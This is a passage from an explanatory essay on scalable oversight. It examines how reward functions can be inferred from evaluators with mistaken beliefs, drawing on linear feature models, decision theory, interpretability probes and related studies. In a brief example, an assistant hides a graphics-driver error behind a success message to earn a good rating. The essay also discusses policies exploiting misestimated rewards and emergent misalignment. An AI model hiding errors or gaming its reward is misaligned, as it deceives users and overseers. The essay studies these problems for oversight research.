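If people do choose by regret, their choices can also help identify the constant, because raising the reward of every step can change which behaviour is best, and with it the regrets and the choices. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited choices based on regret determine which policies are optimal, even when trajectories differ in length. However, their rule assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. They note that this is less true for tasks in which people have less expertise, and those are the tasks that scalable oversight is concerned with.

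The two rules are equivalent for complete trajectories with the same starting point and predictable results, because nothing happens afterwards. Short clips are harder to fit into the linear feature model. An evaluator who thinks about the rest of the journey might believe that the two agents above will take five and nine steps in total, and so rate them −5 and −9. The developer must then know what continuation the evaluator imagines. If the evaluator imagines the best one, that continuation depends on the feature rewards the developer is trying to find, but the linear feature model takes believed strengths as given.

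### Training people to follow the rule

A developer can try to get people to follow the rule that the algorithm assumes, instead of looking for a rule that fits people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. In each experiment, they steered one group toward total reward and another toward regret, and compared both with a control group.

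| Intervention | People per group | Shift toward total reward | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity beside each clip | 39–43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Teaching it in one game and comparing clips in another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant |

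Showing people the quantity worked even though nobody told them to use it. But a developer can't do this in practice, because calculating either quantity requires knowing the rewards the developer wants to find.

Teaching is more practical. Participants practised the calculation, received feedback on their choices and then compared 50 pairs of clips. When the clips came from a game with a spaceship instead of a van, the regret training no longer had an effect. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. On a seven-point scale, people in the regret group rated their ability to do the calculation at 4.6, compared with 6.0 in the total-reward group, and they found it harder to focus. The control group's choices already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

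Changing the question is the easiest intervention. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", while the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about outcomes had a significant effect, and that effect was small.

The effect of a question can also be hard to predict. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, a good decision can turn out badly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them think about where the van ended up as well as what it had earned. The question did not significantly move choices in that direction, but it significantly moved them toward regret, which does not depend on luck.

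These results are tentative because each group had about ten people. The statistical tests also compared individual choices rather than people, so a few unusual participants could have strongly influenced the results.

Following a rule more closely didn't always give the developer better rewards, either. People who had learned to choose by total reward followed that rule closely, but the rewards inferred from their choices led to near-optimal behaviour less often than those inferred from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the rule itself, since choices based on total reward may not contain enough information to determine the best behaviour.

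The same participants only partly agreed with the rule. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, they averaged 4.2 out of 7, while the regret group averaged 6.3 for its own rule. The researchers had told everyone what each object in the game was worth, so the experiments can't show whether practising a rule that people only half accept would also change what they value.

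## Values and judgements that do not add up feature by feature

Every calculation so far multiplies feature strengths by feature rewards and adds up the results. Lang and Forré acknowledge that this is an assumption and leave non-linear models to future work. It combines three assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

| Assumption | What it requires | An evaluator who breaks it |
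|---|---|---|
| Additive value | A feature adds the same amount to the true return whatever else is present | Minds a vulnerability only in code that works |
| Shared weights | The rating uses the same feature rewards as the true return | Lets the last few seconds of a clip outweigh the rest |
| Proportional belief | A feature counts in proportion to its believed strength | Marks down anything they are unsure about |

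An evaluator with additive values who rates every observation by its expected return satisfies all three. But people may not have additive values, and they may not rate by expected return.

### Any return function is linear in "goodness"

A linear model can fit any evaluator if we are free to choose the features. The one-feature "goodness" model from the button case fits everyone, including all three evaluators in the table. It is also complete, because one non-zero rating determines its only feature reward. So saying that someone's values are linear rules nothing out unless the features are specified.

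Lang and Forré therefore want two more things from a belief model. It should be easier to know than the return function, and it should make the return function easy to work out from the ratings. "Goodness" meets the second requirement but fails the first. They call these requirements philosophical assumptions because their theorems hold without them, but much of the model's content comes from them. Using the model with these requirements means assuming, possibly wrongly, that a person's values add up over features that a developer can measure without already knowing what the person values.

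### When features interact

Suppose that code is either valid or not, and either vulnerable or not. Valid code is worth 4, and code that is both valid and vulnerable loses 10. A vulnerability in code that doesn't run doesn't lower its value, because nobody can exploit it.

| | Secure | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4 | −6 |
| Invalid | 0 | 0 |

No separate rewards for validity and vulnerability fit these four values. If the rewards simply added up, making the code valid would change its value by the same amount whether or not it was vulnerable. Here it adds 4 if the code is secure and subtracts 6 if it is vulnerable. The least-squares fit gives validity a reward of 0.67 and vulnerability a reward of −3.33. Vulnerable code then scores higher if it works (−2.67) than if it doesn't (−3.33), which reverses their order in the original values.

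Uncertainty adds another difficulty. Suppose the evaluator gives each property a probability of 0.5. If they think the two always occur together, the chance of both is 0.5 and the rating is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3. If they think the two never occur together, it is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The believed strengths are 0.5 and 0.5 in both cases, so no single set of feature rewards can produce both ratings.

Adding a third feature, "valid and vulnerable", restores the linear form. Its strength is the product of the other two when each is 0 or 1, and its reward is −10. Validity keeps its reward of 4, and vulnerability on its own gets 0. But the developer now has to know the probability the evaluator gives the combination, and the two separate probabilities only limit it to between 0 and 0.5. Suppose the developer knows that validity has a reward of 4 and multiplies the probabilities to get 0.25. They would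 infer a reward of −20 for the combination from the rating of −3, and a reward of 0 from the rating of 2.

One extra question to the evaluator would settle this case, but longer lists of features are harder. Four features have 11 possible combinations of two or more, and twenty have over a million. A developer who includes every combination can express any values over present-or-absent features, but must then find a separate reward for almost every kind of trajectory.

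### When adding is legitimate

Decision theorists, including Peter Fishburn, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, worked out when a sum over features can represent someone's values. The condition, called additive independence, is that the person finds two gambles equally good whenever both give each feature the same probabilities, regardless of how the features are combined.

The code evaluator fails this test. One gamble is a coin toss between valid, vulnerable code and invalid, secure code, and the other is between valid, secure code and invalid, vulnerable code. In both gambles, the code has a 50% chance of being valid and a 50% chance of being vulnerable, but the first gamble is worth −3 and the second is worth 2.

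To see why the condition leads to a sum, write v(1, 1) for the value of having both features, v(1, 0) for having only the first, and so on. If the two gambles are equally good, then

v(1, 1) + v(0, 0) = v(1, 0) + v(0, 1),

and rearranging gives

v(1, 1) − v(0, 1) = v(1, 0) − v(0, 0).

The first feature therefore adds the same amount with or without the second. A developer could describe such gambles to an evaluator in words. The evaluator wouldn't have to find vulnerabilities, so a tendency to miss them when reading code would not affect the answer.

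*Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) describes a weaker condition, that trade-offs among some attributes never depend on the levels of the rest. This condition allows an additive function to represent the person's ranking of outcomes, but a correct ranking isn't enough for the linear feature model. Suppose an evaluator values an explanation at its accuracy times its clarity, each scored from 1 to 3. Adding the logarithms of the two scores ranks all explanations correctly. But an even chance of (1, 1) or (3, 3) has an expected value of 5, and an even chance of (1, 3) or (3, 1) has an expected value of 3. An evaluator who was unsure in these ways would give ratings of 5 and 3, while any sum of separate terms for accuracy and clarity would have the same expected value in both cases. The review chapter *Multiattribute Utility Theory (MAUT)* emphasizes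 a related distinction, between how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another and how they choose between risky alternatives.

If additive independence fails, the developer still has simpler options than giving every combination its own reward. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* assumes a weaker condition, that someone's preferences between gambles on one attribute don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. The additive function is a special case of the forms this allows. *A Fractional Hypercube Decomposition Theorem for Multiattribute Utility Functions* gives conditions for several non-additive forms with interaction terms. Each interaction term could become a product feature if the developer can find out what the evaluator believes about it.

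### Judging an experience by its worst moment and its end

Shared weights can fail even if value is additive and the evaluator knows exactly what happened. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had people hold a hand in cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14 °C for 60 seconds. The long trial, with the other hand, added 30 seconds during which the water gradually warmed to 15 °C. Most people found the extra 30 seconds distinctly less painful, but still painful. When they later chose which trial to repeat, a significant majority picked the long one. The paper links this to other evidence that duration matters little when people look back on an unpleasant experience, and that its worst and final moments often dominate.

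To put this in the linear feature model, suppose, with invented numbers, that the water at 14 °C causes 8 units of discomfort per second and that this rate falls steadily to 4 over the extra 30 seconds.

| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| Total discomfort | 480 | 480 + 30 × 6 = 660 |
| Worst moment | 8 | 8 |
| Final moment | 8 | 4 |
| Return, if only the total matters | −480 | −660 |
| Rating, as minus the average of worst and final | −8 | −6 |

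Given enough ratings like these, a developer who assumes shared weights would conclude that the total doesn't matter and that adding milder pain to the end of an experience improves it.

The experiment doesn't show that this conclusion is wrong. People may have misremembered how much the long trial hurt, which is a kind of mistaken belief the model already handles. They may have remembered correctly but judged by weights that they would reject on reflection. Or they may really care more about an experience's worst and final moments, which can be features of a whole trajectory, than about its length. In that case the ratings are right and the return in the table is wrong. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) discusses the moral problem that such judgements create for doctors, who can sometimes make a patient judge an episode less bad by prolonging the pain and reducing it at the end. Asking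 people how long each trial lasted might reveal a false memory, but it wouldn't show which weights are true.

Ratings are informative about values only because the formulas for the return and the rating share feature rewards. Suppose the developer enters every feature twice. One copy has a believed strength of 0 and affects only the return, while the other has a true strength of 0 and affects only the rating. The ratings then depend only on the rewards of the second copies, so every additive return function fits them.

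Relaxing the assumption for one known influence is much safer. Suppose an evaluator takes off 0.01 points per unit of total discomfort and another 0.5 per unit of discomfort at the final moment. The ratings are −4.8 − 4 = −8.8 for the short trial and −6.6 − 2 = −8.6 for the long one. If the developer knows that the final moment sways this evaluator but has no extra value of its own, they can give it a true strength of 0 in both trials and a believed strength of 8 in the short trial and 4 in the long one. The two ratings then determine both weights. Without the final moment, the returns are −4.8 and −6.6, so the short trial is better, even though the evaluator rated it slightly lower.

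Lang and Forré's theory allows for a feature like this. They call a belief model faithful if any two allowed lists of feature rewards that give every trajectory the same return also give every observation the same rating. A feature that affects ratings but not returns violates this condition. They consider faithfulness reasonable but don't assume it, because real evaluators may not be that rational and their recovery theorem doesn't need it.

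### A judge who dislikes uncertainty

Under proportional belief, an evaluator who is 50% sure of a grasp worth 10 gives it 5. A cautious evaluator might give less, for example the expected return minus half its standard deviation, a measure of how much the return might vary. For a single feature with probability p and a reward of 10 or −10, the standard deviation is 10√(p(1 − p)). A developer who assumes proportional belief divides this rating by p and gets the inferred rewards in the table.

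| Probability | Rating of a grasp worth 10 | Inferred reward | Rating of a flaw worth −10 | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | −5 | −2.5 | −25 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 | −7.5 | −15 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 8.3 | −10.5 | −11.7 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The developer undervalues good things that are hard to see and exaggerates how bad hidden flaws are. At a probability of 0.1, the developer even gets the sign of the grasp's value wrong. The error depends on how sure the evaluator is, so a developer who has ratings at several levels of confidence will notice that they are inconsistent, but ratings at a single level would not reveal the error.

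Adding "uncertainty" as a feature helps here too. Its believed strength is √(p(1 − p)), and its true strength is 0 because what actually happened isn't uncertain. The ratings at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9 then give two equations, and solving them gives r = 10 for the grasp and r = −5 for uncertainty. With several uncertain features, this method gets complicated because the standard deviation depends on all their rewards and on which features the evaluator expects to occur together.

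It would be simpler to use only observations about which the evaluator feels sure, even if mistaken, because this kind of evaluator's doubts cause more trouble than their confident mistakes. For example, an evaluator who is certain that the hand has the ball gives a rating of 10 whether or not it does, and a developer who knows about this belief infers the correct reward.

### Good predictions from wrong weights

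Psychologists have long used weighted sums to predict what judges will say. In the lens model, which Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgement in 1955, a judge sees a case only through a set of cues, and a weighted sum of those cues serves as a model of the judge. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that such sums have been extremely successful when each cue counts in the same direction whatever the values of the others. The code example breaks this condition, because validity is good in secure code and bad in vulnerable code. Dawes adds, following the psychologist Paul Hoffman, that the sum only simulates the judges, who need not be adding anything up in their heads.

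Researchers then used the sums instead of the judges to make predictions. In one study, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of 90 first-year students from ten measures, such as test scores and ratings by peers. A linear model of each judge predicted the actual grades better than the judge did. The natural explanation was that the model captured the judge's principles and removed the inconsistency. To test this, Dawes and Corrigan replaced the judges' weights with random ones, keeping only the signs. The table shows average correlations with the true outcome.

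| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Grades, with judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Grades, with judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

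Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better, so the judges' weights contributed little beyond their signs. Dawes explains that predictions barely change over a wide range of weights. Even X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. Fitted weights are also unstable in small samples, and Dawes says they need up to 15 or 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights.

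A model can predict an evaluator's grades well and still be wrong about the evaluator's values. Suppose the evaluator's true return is X + 2Y and the developer infers 2X + Y. The developer's predictions will be fairly accurate on ordinary examples. But if an AI system can produce 10 units in total of X and Y, training it on the inferred rewards will make it produce only X. Its true return will then be 10, when producing only Y would have given 20.

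A good fit doesn't show that value is additive either. In the ellipse experiment, the researchers calculated each ellipse's value from its size, eccentricity and greyness as ij + jk + ik. Every term is a product, yet an equally weighted sum of the three features had a correlation of 0.97 with this formula. The sum works well on a typical range of ellipses but fails at the extremes. It treats (5, 5, 5) and (15, 0, 0) as equal, although the formula gives 75 for the first and 0 for the second. An AI system in training is quite likely to end up at such extremes if they are easier to reach.

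### Do ratings of AI responses add up?

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) fits a weighted sum of features to people's ratings of AI responses. An increase of one standard deviation in length is associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, and the same increase in lists and headings with a rating 1.93 points higher. Refusals and disclaimers are associated with a rating 2.14 points lower. These weights vary with the conversation. When the topic is controversial, the weight on length is 1.68 points higher, the penalty for refusal language is 1.18 points smaller, and the weight on relevance to the prompt is 1.43 points lower.

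So simple additivity fails for these features, but the problem is manageable. The developer can see the prompt and add features such as "length in a controversial conversation", and the evaluator is unlikely to be wrong about the topic. The assumption of shared weights is more doubtful. People who rate longer answers higher may value the extra detail, or they may be impressed by length they don't value, and a weight of 5.56 is compatible with both.

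The weights also predict preferences only slightly better than chance. Weights from the first turn of a conversation predicted the preferred response in 54.8% of 17,908 later pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a hard test because both responses in each pair came from the same model. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise finds a slight preference for longer and more positive responses, but not enough to explain its model's predictions. That model, which combines a numerical representation of the text with measured features such as length, refusals and toxicity, reaches an AUC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

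In another test, *reward-lens* (2026) extracts a direction in a reward model's internal activity for each of six concepts, including agreement, verbosity and hedging, and shifts the activity along that direction by varying amounts. In the reward model Skywork, the score rises almost perfectly linearly as the shift grows. In another model, ArmoRM, the same shifts hardly change the score, with a slope of 0.0034 for agreement compared with 1.002 in Skywork.

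The straight lines are weaker evidence for additive values than they look. Each of Skywork's six slopes is about 2.9 times its direction's alignment with the weights that produce the final score, as one would expect if the push passed almost unchanged to a last step that is linear by design. The experiment also varies one concept at a time, so it can't reveal interactions between concepts. And it measures what a reward model scores highly, which may differ from what people value.

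*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of people's judgements any list of named features can capture. It uses 317 million human judgements on 2.8 million texts, such as whether a project accepted a piece of code, whether a conference accepted a paper and how many votes a story received. Language models proposed criteria for predicting these judgements, and programs or language models scored the texts on each criterion. The researchers trained one model to predict the judgements from the scores and another to predict them from both the scores and the texts. The first model could combine the scores in ways other than adding them up, but it still did worse than the second, by 8% to 28% across tasks in software engineering and by 8% to 26% in mathematics. The shortfalls were largest in peer review and creative writing.

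Spangher and colleagues also estimated how much their search for criteria had missed, so the shortfall probably isn't just due to stopping too early. The shortfall suggests that a developer with a list of named features will miss part of what people respond to, even with a flexible way of combining them. A plain weighted sum would miss more, but predicting judgements of these texts might not show how much more. People wrote the texts, and they had little reason to produce the odd combinations of features that an AI system might find in training. If code that works well but leaks every password hardly ever occurs in the data, accounting for that interaction adds almost nothing to average accuracy, however much people would mind such code.

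## A language model's internal representations as the features

No list of named features captures everything that people respond to, so Lang and Forré propose using a large language model's activations as the features. Activations are the thousands of numbers that the model calculates as it processes a text. They carry information about the text in a form people can't read directly. Each activation would count as one feature, even if it means nothing to the evaluator by itself.

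Lang and Forré describe a procedure that a developer could carry out in five steps:

1. Record a capable model's activations as it reads full trajectories. These are the true strengths, and this is the full version of the model.
2. Build an evaluator version of the same model, whose activations represent what the evaluator would believe after seeing an observation. These are the believed strengths.
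3. Collect ratings and fit a linear reward probe, which is a list of weights, one per activation. The weighted sum of the evaluator version's activations should match the ratings.
4. Apply the same weights to the full version's activations to estimate the return of any trajectory.
5. Train a policy to score well on these estimates.

For example, suppose a model has only two activations. One is the number of working functions in a block of code plus the number of vulnerabilities, and the other is the number of working functions minus the number of vulnerabilities. As in the code review case, the evaluator values a working function at 4 and a vulnerability at −10, and misses one of two vulnerabilities.

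| Block | Evaluator version | Rating | Full version | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-flaw | 1, 1 | 4 | 2, 0 | −6 |
| Obvious-flaw | 2, 0 | −6 | 2, 0 | −6 |

If the weights are a and b, the ratings give a + b = 4 and 2a = −6, so a = −3 and b = 7. These weights give the hidden-flaw block its correct return of −6 when applied to the full version. The developer did not need to know that half the difference between the two activations is the number of vulnerabilities.

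The covering theorems require a linear translation of this kind only to exist and to work for both versions. The model must also be complete and capable. If the evaluator cares whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, for example, the activations can contain the answer only if the model can work it out. Lang and Forré assume this much capability because scalable oversight is about powerful future systems.

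### Showing the model only what the evaluator saw

The simplest evaluator version is the same model with restricted input. If the evaluator saw a clip from one camera, the model gets only that clip while the developer fits the probe. Lang and Forré suggest this for research prototypes in which evaluators make mistakes only because they lack information, so greater capability wouldn't help.

The procedure is then almost ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model is given only what the evaluator could see. In the graphics-driver example, the user sees a success message and gives a good rating, although the log shows that the assistant hid an error. A reward model that is given the log during training will associate hidden errors with good ratings. Training it on the success message alone prevents this, but it will penalise hidden errors later only if the user has caught the assistant hiding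 an error in some other observation and rated it badly.

Restricting the input fails if the model infers more from an observation than the evaluator does. A capable model might tell from a shadow that the robot hand isn't touching the ball, and the probe would then learn to give hovering a good rating. The model and the evaluator may also fill in missing information differently. In the button case, for example, the evaluator assumed that the hand never hits a wall. In code review, restricting the input doesn't help, because the evaluator misses the flaw even when shown the whole block.

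### Prompting the model to think like the evaluator

For evaluators who lack competence rather than information, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model with an instruction such as "Think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", or fine-tuning it to imitate the evaluator. They call the prompt speculative because a model may imitate people in its outputs but not in its activations.

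Even getting a model's outputs to reflect someone else's limited or mistaken beliefs is hard. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) compares the problem to people's difficulty in setting aside what they know when they reason about someone who knows less. Its example is a model that understands a Spanish sentence but has to answer as a character who doesn't. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), language models played students with a particular misconception and then received feedback. Almost regardless of whether the feedback addressed that misconception, they dropped it and solved the problem again from their own knowledge. Prompting them to consider whether the feedback was relevant didn't help.

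The model might represent the evaluator's view alongside its own. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), summarised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), reports evidence of this. The researchers gave two small models stories in which a character has a false belief, for example that the chocolate is still in the cupboard where he left it. Linear probes could decode both the character's belief and the view of a reader who knows everything. Pushing the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' answers, so these representations seem to affect behaviour.

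That would be a problem for the proposal. Suppose one direction in the activations represents "there is a flaw" and another represents "the evaluator sees a flaw". The table leaves out the 4 points for the working function.

| Block and version | There is a flaw | The evaluator sees a flaw | Rating or estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-flaw, evaluator version | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Obvious-flaw, evaluator version | 1 | 1 | −10 |
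| Either block, full version | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probe fits both ratings by giving the first direction a weight of 0 and the second a weight of −10. But the full version processes the code without any mention of an evaluator, so the second direction is inactive and flaws appear not to matter. A developer who could find both directions could move the weight from the second to the first. However, the developer would then have to work out what the activations mean, and avoiding that work is one of the proposal's main attractions.

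### Does playing a role change what a model represents as true?

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this by giving models the roles of historical figures such as Darwin. It looked at statements that the person would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an aether. Linear probes trained on 800 true and 800 false statements measured how true each statement looked in the model's activations, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

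A system prompt made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but barely changed the model's representation of truth. The table shows the results of training the same model in three ways.

| Training | Shift toward "true" | Claims defended when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| On 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% |

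(Emergent misalignment means that training on narrow harmful examples makes a model misbehave broadly. For that row, the researchers used different false statements, and the shift is for those about historical atrocities.)

The roles did have some effect on the truth scores. With either a prompt or the 300 answers, scores fell less for false statements the character would have believed than for false statements the character would have rejected, and this held for all 15 personas. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn that their probes may measure something related to belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

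Shifts of this size would barely improve the estimate in the code review example. Suppose the developer already knows that a working function is worth 4, and the evaluator version should represent the hidden flaw as 0 but only moves it from 1 to 0.95. The least-squares estimate for a vulnerability is then −10/(1 + 0.95²) ≈ −5.3, hardly better than the −5 the developer would get by assuming that the evaluator sees everything. A shift of 0.28 would give −6.6.

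Lampinen, Li and colleagues found much larger changes in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They fitted a "factuality" direction in the model Gemma 3, then replayed conversations to it, including one in which a model discusses its own consciousness and one in which a model ends up describing itself as a god. For questions about the conversation's topic, the direction reversed, so false answers looked more factual than true ones. For general science questions, it hardly changed.

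The two results are compatible if a long conversation in a role affects a model more than a description of the role does. Lampinen and colleagues also found a much weaker effect from a science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as a story. Asking a model to think like an evaluator also makes it obvious that the model is playing a part, so I expect the smaller effect there too, though nobody seems to have tested this. Even a large change wouldn't be enough, because the activations must match the evaluator's beliefs about each observation, and reversing true and false would turn every correct belief into an error.

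Lang and Forré's more hopeful evidence comes from Centaur (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), a language model trained to predict how people behave in psychological experiments. Its activations can also help predict people's brain activity during the same task. Critics doubt that it tells us much about how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms and could be fitted to data that have nothing to do with people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could produce the same outputs.

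The proposal requires only that the model's activations can be translated into the person's beliefs, not that the model thinks like a person. Matching outputs can't establish either. The brain data are more relevant because they concern the activations directly, but activations could predict brain activity and still represent a flaw that the person missed.

### Using an earlier checkpoint

Lang and Forré's remaining option is to use an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. It would be less capable than the finished model and might have the same blind spots as the evaluator. Those blind spots would be real, so the checkpoint wouldn't have to simulate them.

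*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gives some support for this. It says that before models are trained to follow instructions, they can reproduce false facts and wrong methods typical of people. But it also says that these models struggle to "unknow" things, since their training data include Wikipedia and many books. A checkpoint that misses as many flaws as the evaluator may miss different ones. For example, it could overlook a loop that runs once too often, which a programmer would spot, but recognise an obscure vulnerability the programmer has never heard of.

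The directions in the activations may also move during training. Sturgeon and colleagues compared truth probes from before and after the training that produced emergent misalignment, and found a cosine of about 0.58 between the two directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. If the direction for vulnerabilities moved that much between the checkpoint and the finished model, a weight of −10 learned on the checkpoint would have the effect of a weight of only −5.8 in the finished model. The weight would also apply to anything else that now lies along the old direction. Fine-tuning an evaluator to make a new version could cause the same problem, although the truth directions stayed close to the original ones after persona training.

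### Can a weighted sum of activations recover the evaluator's features?

The proposal relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions in their activations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes it as

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M,

where f(x) is the list of activations for a text x, each z is the strength of a feature and each a is that feature's direction. Only a few of the features are present in any one text.

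This formula translates features into activations, but covering requires translating activations into features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) treats these as separate claims and finds a gap between what linear and non-linear methods can read. For example, suppose two activations store three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. The evaluator values the first feature at −10 and the others at 0, and rates one observation of each. No pair of weights fits all three ratings, because the three directions add up to zero, so the predicted ratings must too. The least-squares weights give −6.7 for the first feature and 3.3 for each of the others, which assigns positive value to two features the evaluator doesn't care about.

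Features interfere with one another much less when a model has thousands of activations. Such a model can store far more features than it has activations if approximate readings are good enough. But Lang and Forré assume an exact translation.

Some features may not be stored as single directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all features are linear, from a weak form, in which some are. Days of the week are a counterexample to the strong form because language models represent them as a circle. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the strong form is "almost certainly false" for language models, but directions can approximate some features that people understand, including sentiment and truthfulness.

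The proposal needs the weak form only for the features that this evaluator cares about, but it needs their exact strengths. Most of the evidence comes from probes that sort texts into two classes, which is easier than measuring strength. Suppose an evaluator values a delivery on Saturday at 10 and on any other day at 0, and the model represents the seven days as equally spaced points on a circle. The best linear fit, including a constant, gives Saturday 4.3 and Friday and Sunday 3.2 each. Saturday still scores highest, so the probe can classify the days perfectly, but using it as a return function gives a Friday delivery three-quarters of the value of a Saturday one.

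Lang and Forré are encouraged by sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list, ideally with one direction per concept. They describe these autoencoders as linear maps from activations to readable features, but common designs are not quite linear because they set weak features to zero after the linear step.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes trained on sparse autoencoder features work better than probes trained on the activations themselves. For each of 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on a front page, they picked the best method on validation data. Adding sparse autoencoder probes to the options slightly lowered average performance, although these probes were picked for 14 tasks. Adding them also didn't help on average when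 data were scarce or unbalanced. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language, the sparse autoencoder probes often did worse than logistic regression, a plain linear probe.

Sparse autoencoders seemed to have an advantage when a probe could combine information from several words, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) reports that the advantage shrank once plain probes could do the same. The survey adds that studies with more positive results used different classifiers and baselines, so the findings need not contradict each other.

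These results weaken the case that sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses. They matter less for the proposal, because its reward probe is a plain linear probe. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found are more worrying, because a developer fits the probe on short observations but applies it to full trajectories, which may include long conversations. If a direction reverses partway through a conversation, a fixed weight will reward what it should penalise.

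### Thousands of activations need thousands of ratings

The span condition also has to hold for the activations. Suppose the developer uses 4,096 activations, has no prior constraint on the weights, and the full version's activations for different trajectories span all 4,096 dimensions. The evaluator version's activations must then span them too, which takes at least 4,096 rated observations with linearly independent activations. If the full version's activations span only 200 dimensions, 200 observations can be enough. The number doesn't depend on how few things the evaluator cares about, because the developer also has to learn which directions don't affect the ratings.

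With exactly 4,096 such ratings, the probe fits perfectly however noisy they are. Suppose the activations vary like independent draws from a normal distribution, the trajectories follow the same distribution as the observations, and each rating has an error with standard deviation s. For d activations and n ratings, the typical error in an estimated return is then

s × √(d/(n − d − 1)).

It takes 8,193 ratings to bring this down to s, and about 41,000 to bring it down to a third of s. It would probably take more with real observations, since many of them resemble each other.

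Developers usually avoid needing so many observations by penalising large weights. The probe then gives a weight of zero to any direction that the observations don't cover. This works well for things the evaluator doesn't care about, such as the colour of the code editor. But if the evaluator never notices a vulnerability, the probe also gives vulnerabilities a weight of zero. Lang and Forré therefore want observations to be varied and understandable enough that the evaluator detects each kind of problem at least some of the time.

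A direction that represents "this flaw is hard to spot" is especially hard to cover. An evaluator who misses a flaw doesn't believe it is there, let alone that it is hard to spot, so the features for the flaw and for "hard to spot" should both be 0 in the evaluator version, while both are 1 in the full version. The ratings can't determine the weight on "hard to spot" unless someone points out such a flaw to the evaluator before the rating.

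### A small average error can still produce a bad policy

The covering theorem requires an exact match, and Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate covering to future work. Errors could grow as they did for the cellar story. If the evaluator version's beliefs make each predicted rating wrong by 0.1, that story's estimated return could be wrong by about 1. Comparisons add another source of error. Activations don't add up to a fixed total, so an unknown constant in the ratings can change the order of the returns.

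Even a very accurate probe may not be safe to optimise. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) argues that low training error does not guarantee low regret. Training error is an average over the data, so it can be low even when the learned reward is badly wrong in rare cases, and optimisation can lead a policy to those cases.

Suppose the estimated return is exact for 999 of every 1,000 trajectories in the data. The remaining one has a true return of −10 and an estimate of 20, so the average error is 0.03. If the best trajectory has a true return of 10, a policy that maximises the estimate will always choose the misestimated one and get −10 instead of 10, a regret of 20. More data of the same kind would mostly confirm that the probe is accurate.

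Lang and Forré point out that the probe goes through two such changes. It learns from the evaluator version's activations but has to work on the full version's, and then the policy changes which trajectories occur. A low error on held-out ratings doesn't show whether the probe can handle either change. Where suitable experts exist, having them carefully check some of the trained policy's trajectories would be a better test.

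### How the proposal differs from weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns and colleagues (2023) studied weak-to-strong generalisation, which means training a capable model on labels from a weaker supervisor in the hope that the model learns what the supervisor meant, even where the labels are wrong. Lang and Forré consider their proposal a form of this, since they also try to learn correct values from an evaluator with mistaken beliefs.

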